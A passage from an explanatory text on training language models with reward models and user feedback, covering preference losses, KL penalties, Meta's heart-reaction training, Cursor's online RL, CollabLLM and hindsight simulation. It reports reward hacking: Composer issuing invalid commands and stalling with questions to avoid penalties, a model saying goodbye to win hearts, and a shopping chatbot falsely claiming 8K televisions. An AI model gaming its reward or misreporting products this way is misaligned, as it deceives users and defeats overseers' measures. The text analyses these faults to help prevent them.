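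Someone choosing between two close models should check the metric on pairs that are equally close. Gao and colleagues recommend looking at how the two systems' scores differ on each input, rather than at a correlation between the averages of a dozen or so systems, which can change a lot with the sample. They also found that it helps if people judge both systems on the same texts. Using different texts for each system increased the variance of the estimated difference by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset, because one system might have got easier texts.

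## How to train models on what users value

A company with a good measure of what users get from a model may also want to train the model on that measure. People can't score every reply the model produces in training, so developers train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements and use its scores instead.

### From a choice to a training objective

The judgements are often choices between two replies to the same request. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the difference between the two scores determines how likely it thinks a person is to prefer one reply to the other. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model that Chatbot Arena uses for its ranking. During training, the reward model tries to minimise the loss

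$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The garden centre manager preferred Model B's function to Model A's. Suppose the reward model initially scores B's reply at 0.4 and A's at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the reward model gives the manager's choice a probability of 31%, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises B's score and lowers A's. If the two scores swap, the probability becomes 69% and the loss drops to 0.37.

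A lower loss means the reward model predicts the choice better, even if the choice was a mistake, as the manager's was. Adding five points to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so the scores also can't show whether either reply was good enough.

The second stage trains the assistant. Its objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

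Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the divergence between them. The best possible π has each reply's probability under π₀ multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 10% of its replies to some request and is honest in the rest, and the reward model scores flattery one point higher. Training raises the share of flattering replies to 23% if the penalty coefficient β is 1, and to 86% if β is 0.25. A stronger penalty reduces the change, but the reward model still determines its direction.

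### Hearts and accepted suggestions

Some companies use the reactions of real users instead of paying people to compare replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emojis that users of its Meta AI assistant can add to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict how likely a message is to get a heart.

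They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in their second week. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none directly optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score also correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

The researchers then trained three versions, changing only the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed. They randomly assigned users to each version.

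| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% increase has an interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user may send many. The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain lost 16% on helpfulness.

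Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and when one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, since a farewell goes with a satisfying conversation but doesn't cause one. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Some of the lost questions were probably empty, such as offers of further help, but others might have drawn out information the user had left out.

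Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and they warn against relying on it alone.

Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's first trial used, trains on a more practical reaction. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

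$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. That is a sensible improvement, but the company did not report whether anyone finished work sooner. In RealHumanEval, acceptance was a poor guide to time saved.

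Acceptance data also leave out the help that a model failed to offer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a system that stays silent can't observe whether the user needed help. Rewarding acceptance therefore trains a model to make suggestions when they are easy to accept.

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can turn users' responses into a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Replies were also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

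Cursor's agent, Composer, learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that the agent was editing less and less.

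### What the user writes next

A heart reaction shows little about what was good or bad in a reply, but the user's next message often shows more. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on these messages without a separate reward model. In one of its examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains.

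The method shows the same model the complaint and checks how likely it would now be to write each word of its original reply. For word *i*, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(\text{word}_i \mid \text{request, next message})}{\pi(\text{word}_i \mid \text{request})}$$

with both probabilities also taking into account the words already written. Once the model has seen the complaint, "water is wet" becomes less likely, so *A* is negative for those words and training discourages them.

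The researchers trained models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model improved on both but got worse at difficult maths and coding requests. The researchers measured these general improvements on benchmarks, so the results show that users' messages contain useful information, but not that users would prefer the trained models.

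Users' messages can also mislead when the user is unhappy for a bad reason. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on real conversations and identifies justified refusals, so that complaints about them don't teach the model to comply with requests it should refuse. The heart data had a similar bias against refusals, which Meta tried to filter out with little success.

When a model is trained on user feedback, politeness can do more damage than complaints. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model practised shopping for simulated users by day and was trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

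Kongsilp then used a second model to judge the attempts from users' reactions alone. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, because the judge had accepted one to three polite farewells as signs of success. One simulated customer wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" even though the model had bought nothing for them. A later judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but 9 to 22 after 60 days, even though the accepted attempts were still mostly good. Kongsilp attributes the decline to there being too few accepted attempts.

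Reading reactions more accurately did not help when users didn't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, customers could not see the company's records. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models were tiny and the users were simulated, so the rates may not apply to a commercial assistant. But any method that learns from reactions will have this problem when users can't see the result.

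Follow-up messages also show how much users leave out of their first request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, extracted 34,876 expectations from such messages and asked models to predict them from the first request alone. Even with ten guesses per request, the best model covered only about 40% of them. Giving a model predicted expectations raised GPT-4o's score for how well it met the real ones from 2.17 to 2.37 out of 5. When a request leaves out information the model needs, the model may do better to ask the user for it.

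### Rewarding a reply for what follows

A clarifying question usually looks worse than a complete answer to someone who judges only that reply. *CollabLLM* instead bases a reply's reward on how the conversation turns out. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reward is the average over these simulated continuations of

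$$R = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \times \text{length},\ 1) + \text{judge's score}$$

The task score might be whether the final code passes its tests. The second term penalises conversations that take a lot of reading and writing, and λ sets the rate of the penalty. The last term is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

In one case, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed the user also wanted to remove punctuation and common words, and its final code was wrong. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its final code passed every test. An AI judge that looked only at the first replies preferred the wrong code, but the reward based on later turns was much higher for the question.

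Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and spent 10.4% less time. They took longest with the instructed model, partly because it kept asking unnecessary questions.

The participants rated the quality of their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would find them better. They also had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, which makes it hard to know how much time the trained model would save someone who could stop at any time. Training also made the model ask for clarification at times when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it correctly asked for clarification of 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly,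 down from 90%.

A later experiment suggests that the results depend heavily on the simulated user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants that differed only in the simulator used to train them. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user, much as in *CollabLLM*. The other was trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

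When 283 people compared the assistants, they preferred the one trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time, give or take about four points. Role-played users are too cooperative and predictable, so an assistant can learn to do well with them without learning to handle real people. *CollabLLM* did find benefits for people, but on a narrower task and with different models, so both results can be right.

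*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) extends this approach with simulated users that also rate the assistant at every turn. These ratings provide more information for training, but any errors in them become part of the reward.

### Judging after the consequences

A conversation can end before the user finds out whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a judgement.

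Their main test was an online shop in which the chatbot could see each product's features and the customer could not. If a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, buying one without it scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable one scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

When the researchers trained a chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the true value of the purchases fell. In one case the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In hindsight training, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator judged the chatbot knowing that outcome. The chatbot's claims could not change the simulated outcome, so the chatbot no longer gained by exaggerating a product's quality.

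A language model gave all the training judgements, but Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by immediate ratings would have found them equally good. Participants could ask only about a fixed set of topics, and each had a clear requirement that the researchers could check immediately. Simulating the consequences of career advice would be much harder. People who bought nothing also learned nothing more about the products, so their later ratings could not reflect a good purchase they had missed.

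*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for asking real users to judge a model's output after they have acted on it. This would avoid errors in the simulation, but it would take longer, and many users would never answer. Someone must also choose how long to wait. A student who copied a model's solutions might still be pleased a week later, when the homework comes back with full marks, and regret it only after the exam. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training for long-term benefit has to specify whose welfare counts, over what period and by which values.

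### Defences against overoptimisation

Developers have several ways to limit the damage from an imperfect reward, and each addresses a different failure. The penalty for drift keeps the model close to the kinds of replies that people judged to train the reward model, so it helps prevent strange replies that the reward model overrates. It does much less against a fault that was already common, such as the flattery in 10% of the starting model's replies, because the model can repeat that fault more often with little drift.

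The penalty can also fail for very rare replies if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average reward can then rise as high as one likes with almost no drift and no gain in usefulness. Suppose most replies score around 0, but one useless reply in 10,000 scores 100, and one in 100 million scores 10,000. The model could raise its average reward by about 1 in either of two ways:

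| Useless reply | Starting frequency | New frequency | Gain in average reward | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 | 0.036 |
| Scores 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | 0.0008 |

Exploiting the more extreme error raises the reward by the same amount with about 1/44 of the drift. Nearly all the model's other replies stay the same, so users get no benefit from the higher reward. With light-tailed errors, extreme scores are so rare that a model can't exploit them with so little drift.

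The proof shows that such solutions exist, but training may not find them. Capping the reward for each reply rules them out. With a cap of 5, the rarer reply in the table would add only 0.0005 to the average. However, the reward model can still score ordinary flattery above honesty when both scores are below the cap.

Early stopping addresses overoptimisation in the strict sense. In Kongsilp's year-long runs, a model that judged its own attempts with the help of users' reactions reached an average score of 52 around the sixth day and ended the year at 5. Stopping at the peak would have preserved most of the gain, but Kongsilp could locate the peak only because separate tests measured the true outcome. A company without such a measure would see only a rising reward. Early stopping also doesn't help when the reward makes the model worse from the start.

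Using several reward models for the same quality helps when their errors differ. Suppose one gives a flattering reply 9 and another gives it 4, while both give an honest reply 7. Choosing the reply with the higher minimum score selects the honest one. But if both reward models learned from the same voters, who were swayed by flattery, both would probably give the flattering reply 9. Suh and colleagues averaged the scores of two AI judges during training, and the assistant trained with role-played users still earned higher scores from those judges without becoming more popular with people.

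Separate reward models can instead protect separate qualities, as long as a gain in one can't make up for a loss in another. Meta's three reward models each scored replies to a different set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the replies that training rewarded for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the same reply also scores highly on helpfulness. A farewell would then earn the reward where it makes sense, but not in answer to a greeting. Such a constraint protects only the qualities somebody thought to include, and the model may learn to score highly on helpfulness without being helpful.

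Fresh human data corrects a reward that has gone out of date. As training changes the model's replies, judgements of its old replies become less relevant, and new ones can show that people dislike replies the reward model has started to score highly. This is one reason Cursor collects new data for each version. But Composer learned to exploit both of its loopholes while training on fresh data, because the faults were in how Cursor converted users' behaviour into a reward. Fresh judgements also can't correct a mistake that people keep making. If users reliably prefer flattery, the new data will favour it too.

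### Why the new signal is still a proxy

Training on real users' reactions may not remove the proxy. Jackson and colleagues argue that if Composer's reward truly captures what users want, then raising it must lead to a better model. That is correct, but the condition is hard to meet. They also describe each attempt to exploit the reward as a kind of bug report, because real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. Users' reactions can expose broken commands, which cause visible trouble, but are less useful for detecting failures that users can't see. For example, the simulated customers in Kongsilp's customer-service test thanked the agent for work that had failed.

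All these signals are proxies, but some are safer to optimise. One way to compare them is by how easily a model can raise the score without helping the user. A model can earn hearts with a cheerful goodbye, and a coding model can raise its acceptance rate by making only obvious suggestions. This is harder to do when the measure is whether code stays in a project, although bad code also stays if nobody notices the fault. It is harder still with ratings given after the outcome, because false claims about a product no longer work once the buyer has seen it.

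A proxy is also safer when the person judging knows the result and the model can't influence what they believe about it. Hindsight training meets both conditions in a simple shop. When the developer can check the outcome directly, such as by looking for a refund in a company's records, they can reward the outcome itself and use customers' ratings for what the records don't show, such as whether the agent was rude.

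The safer signals tend to be slower and scarcer. Hearts and key presses arrive by the million, but a user may take a month to find out whether advice was good. Kongsilp's results with a more careful judge showed that a small amount of reliable feedback may not be enough for training. A reasonable compromise is to train on the plentiful signal and use the slower one to decide when to stop training or change the reward.

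The company still needs at least one measure that it keeps out of training. Training a model to raise a score will raise that score whether the model has become more useful or has only learned to produce what the reward model scores highly. A measure that was not used in training can help to distinguish the two. Meta's helpfulness score could not fully do so because it was also one of the training rewards, so people might have judged the loss to be larger or smaller than 16%.

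The measure used to test a model should preferably be of a different kind from the one used to train it. Suh and colleagues used different AI judges for training and testing, but the test judges still preferred the assistant trained with role-played users to the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons, while people saw no difference. This may be partly because the judges and the people compared the assistants on different tasks, but a second AI judge can also share the first one's biases. A small randomised trial that records finished work or later regret is less likely to repeat the reward model's mistakes.

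A measure can lose its independence even if nobody trains on it directly. If a company trains models with twenty different rewards and releases whichever does best on the final check, it has begun to optimise for that check. This optimisation is much weaker than training, but it grows with every attempt. For example, the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after withdrawing the GPT-4o update will become less informative if the company keeps adjusting its models until they pass. A company can slow this by running the check rarely and replacing its tasks.
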